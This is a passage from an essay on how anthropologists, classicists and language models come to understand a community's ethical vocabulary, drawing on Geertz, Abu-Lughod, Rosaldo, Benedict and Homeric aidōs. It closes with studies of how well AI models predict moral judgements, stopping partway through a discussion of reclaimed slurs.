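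His account fits Evans-Pritchard well enough, since Evans-Pritchard learned what "bewitched" meant by living with people who used the word, and found no English equivalent. Ruth has a different problem, because the townspeople speak English and their word is spelled exactly like one her friend at home already knows. Her friend would have asked what a Zande word meant, but may not think to ask about this one.

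## How do anthropologists learn another people's ethical words?

When MacIntyre recommended learning a rival tradition's language as a child would, anthropologists had been trying something similar for more than sixty years. Their model was Bronislaw Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. Andrew Beatty's *Anthropology and emotion* describes how Malinowski left the verandah, where earlier fieldworkers had held formal interviews, and listened to what people said as they went about their activities. He found that their conduct often differed from their accounts of it. Someone learning an ethical word has to attend to both, since the townspeople might define "chaste" for Ruth one way and apply it another.

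### Emic and etic

In 1954 the American linguist Kenneth Pike proposed the words "emic" and "etic", from "phonemic" and "phonetic", for two ways of describing what people do. A phonetic description classifies sounds by their physical properties, and a phonemic one by their function in a particular language. English speakers make a small puff of breath after the "p" in "pin" but not after the "p" in "spin", and hardly any of them notice. In Hindi the same difference separates *pal*, a moment, from *phal*, a fruit. A linguist has to ask Hindi speakers whether changing the sound gives them a different word, because she can't discover this by measuring sounds alone.

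Pike thought investigators should study other behaviour in the same way. They have to start with etic categories, which they bring with them and could use anywhere. Then they drop the distinctions that make no difference to the insiders and add the ones that do, until they have an emic description. The insiders may not be able to state it themselves, just as most English speakers can't explain their two kinds of "p".

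This comparison partly supports Hare. Americans hear the same "t" in "top" and "butter", although the tongue moves quite differently in the two words, and perhaps no physical feature is common to everything they hear as "t". Yet a linguist can list the variants and say where each one occurs. If "cruel" worked like this, Victor could finish his list. But a language has only a few dozen units like "t", and the neighbouring sounds largely determine which variant a speaker uses. Nobody has shown that a few facts about an act's immediate circumstances determine whether it is cruel.

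Marvin Harris, an American anthropologist, borrowed the terms "emic" and "etic" in the 1960s but used them differently. He counted an emic description as correct if insiders would accept it as meaningful, while an etic one had to satisfy only scientific observers. Farmers in Kerala, in southern India, told him that they would never shorten a calf's life because their religion forbade it. Yet their male calves died almost twice as often as the females. The farmers thought the males were weaker, but Harris concluded that the farmers were starving them because they had little use for oxen.

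So Pike's etic description is a way into the insiders' system, while Harris's may show that insiders are wrong about what they are doing. Pike and Harris debated the matter publicly in 1988 without settling it. Ruth wants an emic description of chastity in Pike's sense. Victor's failure with "cruel" would not have troubled Harris, who did not judge etic descriptions by whether they predict the insiders' verdicts. A follower of Harris in Ruth's town might find that people condemn widows mainly when there is property to inherit. This would be worth knowing, but it would not tell anyone what "unchaste" means to the townspeople.

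### Geertz on what people see with

Malinowski's widow published his private diary after his death, and it upset many of his admirers because he had written rudely about the islanders and had often wished he were somewhere else. Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, thought the scandal had obscured the better question of how Malinowski understood the islanders, if not through some extraordinary gift of empathy.

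Geertz answers with a distinction borrowed from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. People use experience-near concepts effortlessly to say what they and those around them feel, see or think, while specialists use experience-distant concepts for their own purposes. "Love" is experience-near, and "object cathexis", a psychoanalyst's term for investing emotional energy in somebody, is experience-distant. The two kinds differ by degree, and an ethnographer needs both. If she used only experience-near concepts, she would produce "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a witch", and if she used only experience-distant ones, her ethnography might have been written by a geometer.

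According to Geertz, an ethnographer largely cannot perceive what insiders perceive, but can work out the means by which they perceive it. He studied the words, images and institutions through which people represented themselves to one another, rather than imagining himself as a rice peasant. He moved back and forth between these details and the whole way of life, using each to understand the other. Similarly, a person has to know what baseball is to understand a catcher's mitt, and has to know about things like mitts to follow baseball.

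Geertz's best example is the Balinese word *lek*, which other writers had usually translated as "shame". On his account, the Balinese regard social life as a performance in which each person has a fixed part, and *lek* is close to stage fright, the fear that the performance will fail and the individual will show through. An outsider who thinks *lek* means shame will look for a misdeed behind it, but a man can have stage fright when he has done nothing wrong. The Norwegian anthropologist Unni Wikan, who worked in northern Bali in the 1980s, disagreed with Geertz. She thought that people there kept up their graceful manner largely because anyone they offended might turn to sorcery. If she is right, we should expect them to worry less about a critical audience than about one resentful neighbour.

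Geertz denies that ethnographers need special empathy, but this conflicts with Williams less than it may seem to, since Williams also denied that they need telepathy. Geertz accepts that an ethnographer needs ordinary fellow feeling, if only so that people will put up with him. He compares understanding insiders to catching an allusion or seeing a joke, and someone can see a joke without laughing. The important difference is that Williams's ethnographer can apply insiders' concepts to new cases, whereas Geertz mainly promises to interpret what insiders have already said and done. Being able to interpret past uses doesn't guarantee being able to judge new cases, just as many people can explain a poem but could not write its next verse. Ruth needs something closer to the ability to judge new cases, because she has to know what the townspeople will say about the next widow.

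### Hasham among the Awlad 'Ali

Lila Abu-Lughod, an American anthropologist with a Palestinian father, lived with the Awlad 'Ali, Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert, for most of the time from 1978 to 1980. Her book *Veiled Sentiments* (1986) describes what they call *hasham*, a word whose English translations include "modesty", "shame" and "shyness". It covers both the discomfort a person feels before someone of higher standing and the accompanying conduct, such as lowering the eyes, sitting formally, not smoking or laughing freely and, for women, veiling.

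A married woman veils before her father-in-law and other senior men, but usually not before her husband's younger brothers or men of low standing who depend on the family. An outsider who starts from "modesty" will probably expect her to veil before any man who might desire her. Young men also show *hasham* before their fathers and other elders, so rank matters at least as much as sex. People don't always think that more *hasham* is better. A reader's blog post on the book, *Bedouin Hasham in Lila Abu Lughod's Book, Veiled Sentiments*, explains that social equals don't use it with one another, and that leaving it off shows trust. A woman who behaved formally with her closest friend would seem cold.

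The Awlad 'Ali greatly admire independence, which helps explain why they care about *hasham*. Women and young men depend on others, which threatens their honour. Abu-Lughod argues that people who defer by choice keep the honour they would lose by obeying under compulsion. The blog post suggests instead that the purpose of *hasham* is to spare people of lower status embarrassment. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a senior man who disgraces himself. If Abu-Lughod is right, his daughter-in-law has less reason to veil before him because he no longer deserves honour, but if the blog post is right, she has as much embarrassment to avoid as before.

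Abu-Lughod learned some of this by misjudging her own position. Her father insisted on travelling with her to introduce her to her hosts, which embarrassed her. She realized only later that people would have wondered about an unmarried young woman whose family let her go off alone. Her father's visit showed that she had relatives who cared what became of her, and her host's household took her in as something like a daughter.

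She also had to learn where people could set *hasham* aside. She went to study women's lives more generally, as SuperSummary notes in its study guide, and was drawn to the short poems that women recited among intimates. A woman whose husband had taken another wife might say in company that she didn't care, then recite a couplet full of grief to friends. The women warned Abu-Lughod not to show these poems to the men. The Awlad 'Ali admire *'agl*, which SuperSummary's *Veiled Sentiments* defines as self-control and stoicism, and a woman who plainly has strong feelings shows more of it when she masters them in public. Abu-Lughod did not conclude from the public remarks that the women felt little, or from the poems that they secretly despised the code.

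Abu-Lughod could not take on all of this. She watched wives veil before their fathers-in-law, but she was unmarried. She also kept quiet about much of her life in the United States, which would hardly have suited a Bedouin daughter. But Moore's distinction between an engaged and a disengaged grasp does not fit her well, because for nearly two years she dressed, sat and spoke as *hasham* required, among people who judged her by it and whose good opinion she wanted. She was more engaged than Ruth but less engaged than a woman who could not leave the community.

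### Liget among the Ilongots

Michelle Rosaldo and her husband, Renato, spent thirty months between 1967 and 1974 with the Ilongots, about 3,500 people who hunted and grew rice in the hills northeast of Manila. Ilongot men had traditionally taken human heads. Michelle Rosaldo's *Knowledge and Passion* (1980) takes its title from two Ilongot words, *bēya* and *liget*. She translated *liget* with several English words, including "energy", "anger" and "passion".

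Among the Ilongots, an insult or a neighbour's success may fill a man with *liget*, and he may then quarrel, want to kill somebody, or clear a garden faster than anyone else. Women have it too. The Ilongots valued it because they thought nobody would work or have children without it, and worried about it because people who lack the knowledge to direct it become wild or confused. So the word is evaluative without being simply positive or negative. No English word does the same; "anger", for example, isn't used to praise a gardener's hard work.

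According to Michigan Public (2017), Renato Rosaldo first took *liget* to mean something like "energetic" or "productive", a reasonable guess for someone who had heard the word in the gardens. In 1974, Ilongot friends asked him and his wife, Michelle, to play a recording of a headhunting celebration from about five years before. When they heard the boast of a man who had since died, they told the couple to turn it off. In Michigan Public's version, the men looked enraged and said that the tape made their hearts feel *liget* and made them want to take a head. Michelle Rosaldo's own report emphasizes sorrow more. Tukbaw, whom Renato regarded as a brother, told the couple that the song made people think of their dead uncle, and that his heart ached when he saw bachelors he would never lead to take a head. The government had declared martial law, and the Ilongots had heard that headhunting was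 now punished by firing squad.

Renato Rosaldo (1989), in *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, describes how his Ilongot friends corrected him. Older men told him that rage born of grief drove them to kill, and that throwing away the victim's head let them throw away their anger. Rosaldo found this too simple, so he asked a man called Insan whether the victim's death cancelled out the death of the killer's relative. Insan replied that somebody could think such a thing, but that Ilongots did not. Later, when a man who had just lost his seventh child became an evangelical Christian, Rosaldo assumed that he hoped to protect the rest of his family. A friend snapped that Rosaldo had missed the point, and that the man wanted a way to bear his grief now that he couldn't go headhunting.

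The Ilongots could reject Rosaldo's explanations without having a longer one of their own. When the couple asked Tukbaw why Ilongots took heads, he said, "It is our custom." In the village, Victor only recorded verdicts and never told anyone his theory of cruelty, so nobody could tell him it was wrong.

One correction came outside any discussion of headhunting. During the first stay, Renato Rosaldo received a draft notice for the Vietnam War. He expected the headhunters to think a man who didn't want to fight was a coward. Instead they urged him not to go and offered to hide him. They were appalled that an officer could order his own brothers into the line of fire. Anyone who had summed up their outlook as approval of killing would not have predicted this reaction.

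### What bereavement added

In October 1981 the Rosaldos were beginning research with another people in northern Luzon when Michelle fell to her death from a mountain path. When Renato found her body, he was enraged that she could abandon him and that she could have been so stupid as to fall. He writes that he grasped the force of what the older men had said only after this loss, some fourteen years after he first wrote it down.

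WGBH's *A Man Finds an Explosive Emotion Locked in a Word* (2017) describes a later moment when Rosaldo was driving through Palo Alto, California, and had to pull over, and he howled. He then knew that this was *liget*, for which WGBH suggests the English phrase "high voltage". In his own essay, Rosaldo uses the words "anger" and "rage" and writes that he recognized the rage immediately. He credits this partly to his brother's death in 1970 and partly to the Ilongots, who acknowledge such anger openly. His grief helped him understand the Ilongots, but he also understood that grief partly through what they had taught him.

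Renato Rosaldo may not have been able to follow the Ilongots' use of *liget* any better after his bereavement. In 1980 he had already published his friend's explanation of the conversion, and he later wondered how he could have written something so apt without appreciating it. A careful reader of that account could have predicted which men would want to go headhunting, and when. One could therefore argue that bereavement gave him only conviction. But for years he had dismissed the men's explanation of why they killed and looked for a better one, and now he accepted it. It is hard to see how his own explanation could change in this way without a change in what he understood, though he could perhaps have reached it by believing the men sooner.

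Experience can also mislead. Beatty (2019), in *Perspectives*, warns that anthropologists too easily assume empathy with people with whom they share little experience or history. Rosaldo knew this danger and compares Ilongot anger and his own to two circles that partly overlap. He had vivid fantasies about a life insurance agent who refused to accept that Michelle's death was related to her job, but they did not lead him to behead the man and celebrate. In his journal he wished for "the Ilongot solution" and asked whether people who napalm villages can condemn headhunters, but he never says that he came to think headhunting right. No Ilongot was in Palo Alto to tell him whether what he felt there was *liget*.

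Geertz had met a young Javanese man whose wife had also died suddenly. He greeted everybody with a set smile, apologized for her absence, and tried by mystical techniques to flatten his feelings into a level plain. "Be smooth inside and out," he told Geertz. A widower from California who went by his own grief might have looked for rage behind the smile and perhaps found some, but that would not have taught him why the Javanese admired the smile.

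### Sayings and quarrels

Beatty also complains that Michelle Rosaldo strings together things Ilongots told her about their hearts, which he calls "thick commentary rather than thick description", and describes few episodes in which particular people were angry at one another. If he is right, her readers know how Ilongots explain *liget* better than how Ilongots use the word in a quarrel.

Beatty's own fieldwork on the Indonesian island of Nias shows why this might matter. At weddings and feasts there, speakers announce that their hearts are "scorched", "swollen" or "spotted". In *Anger and Anthropology*, Beatty recalls hearing a long, furious speech soon after he arrived and asking a neighbour what it was about. The neighbour replied, "He's asking for more." The speaker was negotiating over a debt, and his feelings were beside the point. He might only have been speaking for his party, with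 nothing of his own at stake. In ordinary life nobody describes anyone as scorched-hearted. An anthropologist who had collected these phrases in interviews could have compiled a good dictionary of Nias emotions and still misunderstood what people were doing with the words.

Beatty saw real anger when a woman died after her brothers gave her a herbal purgative. Her husband burst in and rushed to find a weapon, and his kinsmen held him back for half an hour. Nobody named the emotion. To explain it, Beatty has to say that Nias people revere a wife's family as givers of life and must never attack them. He therefore thinks only a narrative can do justice to such episodes. This objection counts against Michelle Rosaldo's account of *liget* only if Ilongots use the word in ways that their sayings leave out, and Beatty doesn't show that they do.

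The use of such words can also change after the ethnographer leaves. The Ilongots are now generally known as the Bugkalot. In *Envy, Desire, and Economic Engagement Among the Bugkalot (Ilongot) of Northern Luzon*, Yang (2013) finds that idioms of emotion still matter in how they deal with capitalism, but that a new notion of the self is also emerging.

### The anthropologist's own ethical words

Since about 2000, anthropologists have argued over whether philosophers' ethical vocabulary helps or hinders their understanding of other people. James Laidlaw, a British anthropologist, had studied Jains in Jaipur, India. Many were prosperous merchants who revered monks and nuns for owning nothing and sometimes fasting to death. The merchants could not live like that and stay merchants, so each had to decide how much of it to attempt. Laidlaw thought that anthropologists who equated morality with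 a society's rules had little to say about such decisions. He proposed to study freedom, by which he meant people's capacity to step back from their conduct and ask what sort of person to become.

One worry is that freedom is a Western ideal, and that an anthropologist who looks for it will find it everywhere. Saba Mahmood, who was born in Pakistan and taught in the United States, raised a similar worry about "agency" in *Politics of Piety* (2005), a study of women who met in Cairo's mosques to learn Islamic virtues. Feminist scholars tended to look for agency in women's resistance to male authority, but these women were trying to become more obedient to God. Mahmood still used an outside category, Aristotle's idea that people acquire a virtue by practising it, which fitted what the women told her much better. Laidlaw also distrusted "agency", because scholars seemed to apply it only to actions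 they approved of, but he can defend "freedom" in the same way as Mahmood, by pointing to merchants who deliberate about how to live.

In *Ethical Life* (2016), the American anthropologist Webb Keane looks for what societies have in common. People everywhere can see a situation from another person's side, and they ask for reasons when somebody behaves oddly. Keane calls these "ethical affordances", because people can use them in judging one another but need not, much as a chair affords sitting. This lets him compare societies without assuming that they all have a word for virtue. The idea is less useful for understanding a particular word. It may explain why people can feel shy in front of others, but not why a Bedouin wife veils before her father-in-law and leaves her face bare before his youngest son.

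Cheryl Mattingly, another American, already spoke the language of the people she studied. For more than a decade she followed African American families in Los Angeles who were raising children with serious illnesses and disabilities. The parents knew what "a good mother" meant, but often did not know what it required of them in their situation. Until they worked that out, there was no verdict for an observer to predict, and some of them changed their minds.

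The women in Cairo also wanted to change. One of them was outspoken by nature but thought a pious woman should be shy, so she made herself act shyly, and in time she began to feel shy. She saw this as practice, though an outsider might have called it hypocrisy. An ethnographer who lowers her eyes out of politeness is doing much the same thing with a different aim, and after a year or two she may begin to feel shy too.

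## Can ethical words be learned at a distance, mostly from texts?

An ethnographer learns an ethical word among people who can correct her. Some observers cannot live with the people they study, because of a war or because the people died long ago. They have to rely on what those people wrote and on whoever can still explain it.

### Studying Japan from Washington

*The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (Benedict 1946) describes a study of Japan done at a distance. In June 1944 the United States government asked Benedict, an anthropologist, to work out what the Japanese were like. She could not visit Japan because the two countries were at war, so she read novels, memoirs and school textbooks, watched Japanese films, and talked to people in the United States who had grown up in Japan. One of them was Robert Hashima, whom the government had interned after he came back to America in 1941.

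Benedict paid most attention to what baffled her, such as a violent condemnation of something that seemed trivial. She also went over the films with Japanese viewers. In one, a village schoolmaster has collected money to save a girl whose starving parents are about to sell her to a brothel. His mother, who isn't poor, steals the money. He knows this but takes the blame, and his wife drowns herself and their baby. Benedict thought the mother was responsible for the whole tragedy. Her Japanese companion protested that a wiser son might have found a way to reconcile his duty to his mother with his other duties, but could not have respected himself if he had blamed her, even in his own mind.

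Nobody in the film questions the mother's conduct. This was a clue, but an American could easily have taken the silence as the director's way of making her look worse. Benedict needed someone to tell her that she had misread the film.

### Debts, repayments and shame

Benedict's central word is *on*, a debt a person incurs by receiving something. People "wear" an *on* to their parents, their teachers and the Emperor, and to a stranger who runs after their hat on a windy day. Benedict rejected the dictionary translations "love", "kindness" and "obligation" because parents cannot speak of having *on* to their children, as they could if the word meant love.

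She distinguished two kinds of repayment. *Gimu* covers what people owe their parents and the Emperor, and nobody can finish repaying it. *Giri* covers what they owe in-laws, more distant relatives, employers and acquaintances. It is due at a certain time and should match the favour, so it is bad form to repay a minnow with a sea bream. People often repay it unwillingly, for fear that others will say they do not know *giri*.

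Her best evidence comes from *Botchan*, a novel by Natsume Sōseki. The hero lets a fellow teacher buy him a glass of ice water for one and a half sen, a fraction of a cent. When he hears that the man has spoken badly of him, he feels he must return the coins before he can quarrel with him. Yet he has owed his old nurse three yen for years and is comfortable about it, because he regards her as part of himself. Someone who went by the size of the debt would get both cases wrong. The novel also gives the hero's reason for returning the coins, which is that accepting a treat without protest means taking the other man for a decent fellow, and he can no longer do that.

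Benedict explained *on* to Americans by comparing it with a debt to a bank, which they already took seriously. Most of them would think it natural for children to resent a father who had made them a formal loan at interest. This helps explain a letter she found in a Japanese magazine. A widower had stayed single for sixteen years for the sake of his children, who now despised him for living with a former prostitute. The doctor who answered told him that he had made his children wear too heavy an *on* and had then used it to justify himself, so naturally they were against him. The comparison works much as Ruth's memory of her father's diaries does when she tries to understand the widow's letters. It also misleads in a similar way, because a debt to one's parents, unlike a mortgage, can never be fully repaid.

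She also put the duty to avenge an insult under *giri*. A good man, on her account, repays slights as carefully as favours, because leaving either unreturned puts the world out of balance. She called this duty "*giri* to one's name", and admitted that the Japanese had no separate term for it.

Benedict thought the feeling behind much of this was *haji*, or shame. In a guilt culture, she wrote, people have an internal conviction of sin and can get relief by confessing. A shame culture relies on other people's criticism, so confession would only invite trouble. She qualified this contrast more than her reputation suggests. She said that a person may only imagine the audience, and that Japanese people sometimes feel guilt over secret faults as strongly as any Puritan.

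### What Japanese readers thought of it

In 1950 the *Japanese Journal of Ethnology* devoted a special issue to Benedict's book. In *Evaluation and Criticism*, the legal sociologist Kawashima (1950) was amazed by the richness of her data and the sharpness of her insight. He said that her chapters about *on* contributed greatly to the study of Japan, and that nobody in Japan had yet studied words such as *makoto*, which she had shown to mean something quite different from "sincerity". He also agreed that conduct in Japan is governed mostly by the world's contempt and the fear of losing face.

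But Kawashima thought Benedict had misunderstood "*giri* to one's name" and neglected the relation between *giri* and *ninjō*, or natural human feeling. Chikamatsu's puppet play *The Love Suicides at Amijima* (1721) suggests why this matters. A merchant's wife secretly begs his lover, a prostitute, to give him up, and the lover does so out of *giri* towards another woman. When the wife realizes that her rival now means to kill herself, she feels bound by *giri* to save her, and offers to have her own clothes pawned to pay the woman's ransom. Benedict might have predicted that the wife would repay the sacrifice, but her description of *giri* as something people do to avoid losing their good name would not have prepared a reader for the wife's horror at her rival's plan.

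The folklorist Yanagita Kunio welcomed Benedict's method of looking for a people's view of life in their everyday words, but in *The View of Life of the Common Man* he objected to how she had carried it out. She had found the same unease at receiving a favour in three expressions of thanks, *arigatō*, *kinodoku* and *sumimasen*. Yanagita said that they had different origins and ages, so it was misleading to seek a common meaning. An observer who knew exactly when to say "goodbye" in English could make a similar mistake about what people express by it, if he concluded from its origin in "God be with you" that they are commending each other to God.

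Yanagita also thought that Benedict had learned the ethics of one class. The Japanese who explained their country to foreigners had mostly grown up with something like a samurai education, and ordinary people lived in a largely separate world, where vendettas had no place. He traced the fear of ridicule to the samurai too. On guilt, he said that hardly any Christian nation had used a word for sin as often and as conscientiously as the Japanese used *tsumi*. This is a problem for Benedict, because her own method required her to ask what people meant by the word.

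*Haji* may nevertheless matter well beyond the samurai. The psychiatrist Muramatsu (1949), in *Japan*, connected it with religion and family life under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled until 1868. He wrote that because neither Buddhism nor Shinto taught original sin, people who broke a prohibition felt shame and feared losing their group's protection. But he found Japan much less uniform than Benedict did. His grandfather, a former samurai, still bowed at his lord's grave and refused to learn about Western ideas, while his father's generation was liberal and individualistic.

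Other reviewers questioned her sources. According to *From the Standpoint of a Social Psychologist* (1950), most of the people she interviewed had lived in the United States for many years, and her books and films were not suitable for studying contemporary Japan. The philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō, in an essay now available in English as *Queries on the Scientific Value of The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (2016), objected more to her generalizations than to her errors. He thought she had mistaken the slogans of a few militarists for the character of a nation. This kind of mistake is hard to avoid from a distance, because an outsider who reads about old and new customs in books can't easily tell which ones people still take seriously.

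Benedict called *giri* specifically Japanese and said it owed nothing to Chinese Confucianism. But Lee (2014), in *義理論と東アジア*, a study of *giri* and East Asia, treats it as a value the region shares, with a name that came from Chinese learning. Koreans use the same word, pronounced *uiri*, for loyalty between friends. Benedict could be wrong about where *giri* came from and who shares it, and still be right about when a Japanese merchant would feel "cornered" by it, just as someone can use "goodbye" properly without knowing its history.

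Much of Benedict's account therefore survives her critics' objections. She seems to have understood *on* well enough to teach Japanese readers something, and *giri* more narrowly, as a dutiful man of good family might explain it to a foreigner. Her account is hard to check against what Japanese people said later, because so many of them had read it and might have been repeating her views. *Ruth Benedict's Legacy of Shame* reports that her book sold over 1.4 million copies in Japan, and the anthropologist Aoki, in *El caràcter d'El crisantem i l'espasa*, traces its influence on post-war Japanese theories of what makes Japan distinctive.

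### Homer's *aidōs*

Classicists soon borrowed Benedict's distinction. In *The Greeks and the Irrational* (1951), E. R. Dodds described the society in Homer's poems as a shame culture and cited her book for the term. The Greek word is *aidōs*. Translators render it as "shame", "modesty", "respect" or "reverence", depending on the passage, so someone who reads only the translation can't tell that it is one word. It is related to a verb for feeling *aidōs* before somebody and to a common word for the genitals.

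Arthur Adkins's *Merit and Responsibility* (1960) gave an influential account of the values behind such words. Homeric households depended on warriors to protect them, so the strongest terms of praise went to men who succeeded at this, whatever their intentions, and the strongest terms of blame went to failure. Words for fairness and restraint were weaker. When Agamemnon wants to take Achilles' captive, Briseis, Nestor asks him not to, "good though you are". Adkins thought Agamemnon could ignore this request and still be a good man in the Homeric sense. On this account, a powerful man holds back mainly because of what people will say about him, and *aidōs* is his sensitivity to it.

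In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams rejected the view that people who act from shame are simply afraid of being found out. If they were, they would have no settled dispositions, and we could not explain how shame regulated a whole society's conduct. Someone who feels shame may only imagine being seen, and the imagined watcher has to be someone whose reaction he could respect, because he would not care about the contempt of people he despises. The watcher therefore represents standards that he holds himself. Williams also stressed that *aidōs* (shame) has a counterpart in *nemesis*, the indignation people feel at others who lack it. The princess Nausicaa is afraid of gossip if people see her with Odysseus, a stranger, but she adds that she would blame another girl who behaved that way.

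Readers who disagree about the point of *aidōs* will classify Homer's passages differently. In the *Iliad*, Hector stands alone outside the walls of Troy and decides to face Achilles. He says he feels *aidōs* before the Trojans because some lesser man might say that Hector trusted in his own strength and destroyed his people. Hector has just said that he destroyed them by his recklessness, so the lesser man would only be repeating what Hector already thinks. This complicates what otherwise looks like a clear case for Adkins. Earlier, when his wife begs him not to fight, Hector mentions *aidōs* before the Trojans and then says that his own spirit also forbids him to hold back. A reader who follows Adkins can treat this as a second motive, but on Williams's account the two are hard to separate.

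The swineherd Eumaeus, in the *Odyssey*, is a harder case for Adkins. He tells a visiting beggar that he feels *aidōs* about speaking his master's name, even though his master is far away, because his master loved him so much. Nobody would criticize him for saying it, so if *aidōs* is fear of what people will say, he must be stretching the word or merely being polite. If it is regard for people who matter to the speaker, Eumaeus is as good an example as Hector, and a translator who writes "shame" for one and "respect" for the other hides what they have in common.

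Homer often uses "shameless", an adjective formed from *aidōs*, for the suitors who occupy Odysseus' house, eat his cattle and pester his wife. For Adkins, this can't be a very severe criticism, because the suitors remain men of high standing. He can point to Penelope, who tells her son that if someone mistreats a guest in their house, the disgrace will fall on *him*. But the goddess Athena, in disguise, says that any sensible man would be indignant to see so many shameful things going on there. A defender of Adkins may answer that this shame too belongs to the household that tolerates the suitors. So even a remark that seems to settle the question can fit either view.

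Williams's reading fits Hector and Eumaeus better, because it explains both without treating either as an exception. Adkins may still be right that fairness counted for little when a powerful man wanted something, since a society may have a rich notion of shame and still not shame its chiefs for theft.

### The reader's own ethics

Neither Adkins nor Williams came to Homer as Victor came to the village. Adkins wrote at the start of his book that, about duty and responsibility, "we are all Kantians now", then asked why the Greeks were not. Williams thought this question made the Greeks look primitive for lacking something that modern people may not need. He thought that modern people rely on shame far more than they admit, and that someone who notices this in himself is better placed to understand *aidōs* than someone who looks for duty. His own ethics helped him understand the Greeks, but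 a reader might suspect that he read his views into them, since the Greeks he described agreed with him about modern morality.

Williams had earlier said that the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai are no longer real options for us. He still claimed to understand Ajax, the hero of a play by Sophocles, who goes mad, slaughters a flock of sheep believing they are his enemies, and kills himself when he recovers. Ajax asks how he could face his father. Williams took this to mean that Ajax could not go on living as a man who had done such a thing, given what he expected of himself. A reader can follow this without thinking that Ajax should have died. But no ancient Greek can tell the reader whether he has understood it correctly, as Benedict's companion told her about the film.

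### What the writers left out

Texts have an advantage over informants because their authors were usually not explaining themselves to a foreigner. Sōseki wrote for people who knew what it was like to wear an *on*. Insiders also disagree in texts and give reasons. When Odysseus comes home disguised as a beggar, his son sends him food with the message that *aidōs* is no good to a man in need. The poet Hesiod, who wrote as a farmer, says the same and adds that *aidōs* goes with poverty and boldness with wealth. A reader learns from these passages that people could have too much *aidōs*, and that it may have looked different to someone without cattle or slaves to spare.

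In Euripides' *Hippolytus*, Phaedra, who has fallen in love with her stepson, reflects on why people who know what is right fail to do it. She mentions *aidōs* and says that there are two, one not bad and the other a burden on houses, and that if people could clearly tell them apart, the two would not have the same letters. Many scholars take her to mean two kinds of *aidōs*. If so, an Athenian audience in 428 BC heard a character draw a distinction much like the one that Adkins and Williams argue about. Others think she means two kinds of pleasure, because she has just been listing pleasures and the grammar allows it. Anyone in the audience could have settled the question. Michelle and Renato Rosaldo's friends could tell them when Ilongots did not hold an interpretation, but only other scholars can correct a scholar who misreads Phaedra.

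A reader can still test his understanding by covering the end of a speech, guessing whether the speaker will appeal to *aidōs*, and then checking. Occasionally a papyrus from Egypt supplies lines that nobody has read for centuries, and he can test himself on those too. He learns something if the word appears where he didn't expect it. He learns less if it is missing where he did expect it, because the poet may have thought it wrong for the case, had something else to say, or been unable to fit it into the metre. Victor, for all his limitations, had clearer evidence of when a word didn't apply, because he could hear the villagers refuse to call the bonesetter cruel.

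Writers also leave out what everybody around them knows. Benedict noticed that Japanese authors passed over crucial things that were as familiar and invisible to them as the air. Nobody in Ruth's town would write down that the nun is chaste. Homer several times describes Penelope coming down to the suitors with a maid on either side and her veil held before her cheeks. Once she says that she won't go in alone among the men because she feels *aidōs*. Homer never explains the veil, which might express the same feeling, show her rank, or simply be what a lady did with a veil. His audience didn't need an explanation. Abu-Lughod, who had watched women veil for their fathers-in-law but not for their husbands' younger brothers, would at least have known to ask which of the men Penelope was veiling for.

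## How well do language models predict a community's moral judgements?

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word, using text alone and far more of it than any classicist could read. They then adjust it with feedback, often people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to give the kind of answer the raters preferred. Its judgement of a case may therefore reflect both how a community writes and what the raters liked.

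### Everyday norms

The best evidence that models can track a community's judgements comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), which tested how well models predict people's average opinion of everyday behaviour in various contexts. Most of these norms are unwritten. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in American opinion. GPT-5 accounted for 91 per cent, although GPT-4.5 made smaller errors on average. GPT-4.5 and other models came closer to the consensus than nearly all individual people did.

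This is a high standard of tracking. But the consensus is an average, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people starts from something like an average, while each person brings her own quirks. The United States also publishes a great deal about itself, which Ruth's town does not. And norms about what is acceptable are closer to thin concepts than to thick ones like "chaste". The models gave only ratings, so the result doesn't show whether they could explain the point of a norm.

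*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, an earlier model that researchers trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Larger models later came close to the average answers in the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about self-driving car dilemmas. But where people were divided, the models chose almost the same way every time. An observer who always gave the majority's verdict, and never noticed that a case was hard, would miss much of what insiders know about their own word.

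### Telling communities apart

Models do worse when they have to distinguish one community from another. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with worldwide surveys and found that the models made countries look more alike than they are and most topics look more acceptable. Some of the models, including GPT-2, were very old. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged. The models' judgements changed with the language but only partly matched the speakers' values.

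In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), researchers gave models 24 short scenarios in nine languages. In 15 of the scenarios, what people find acceptable might depend on their country's institutions, such as how corrupt its officials are. The other nine were controls. If the models had absorbed each language community's experience, their ratings should have varied more across languages in the first group than in the second, but they did not. The result gives no evidence that the models can track a community's judgements or explain them. But a question in Spanish could be about Spain or Mexico, so the experiment may show only that the language of a question is a poor way to specify a community.

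Some of the reported agreement may also be due to how the questions were worded. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas shifted when the labels on the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Relabelling the options would not change Ruth's judgement about the widow.

### Reclaimed slurs

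Whether a slur is an insult or a term of affection often depends on who uses it, so reclaimed slurs test sensitivity to the speaker, which everyday norms mostly don't. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people judged 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three words: a slur for Black people, a slur for gay men and an insult for women. The judges belonged to the communities concerned and were all recruited through networks for people who work on AI. They marked whether the word was reclaimed and whether it was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post, answering separately for an insider and an outsider as its writer.

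The judges often disagreed. One judge took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" to be about Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.21 for the insult to women, 0.15 for the slur for gay men and 0.06 for the slur for Black people.

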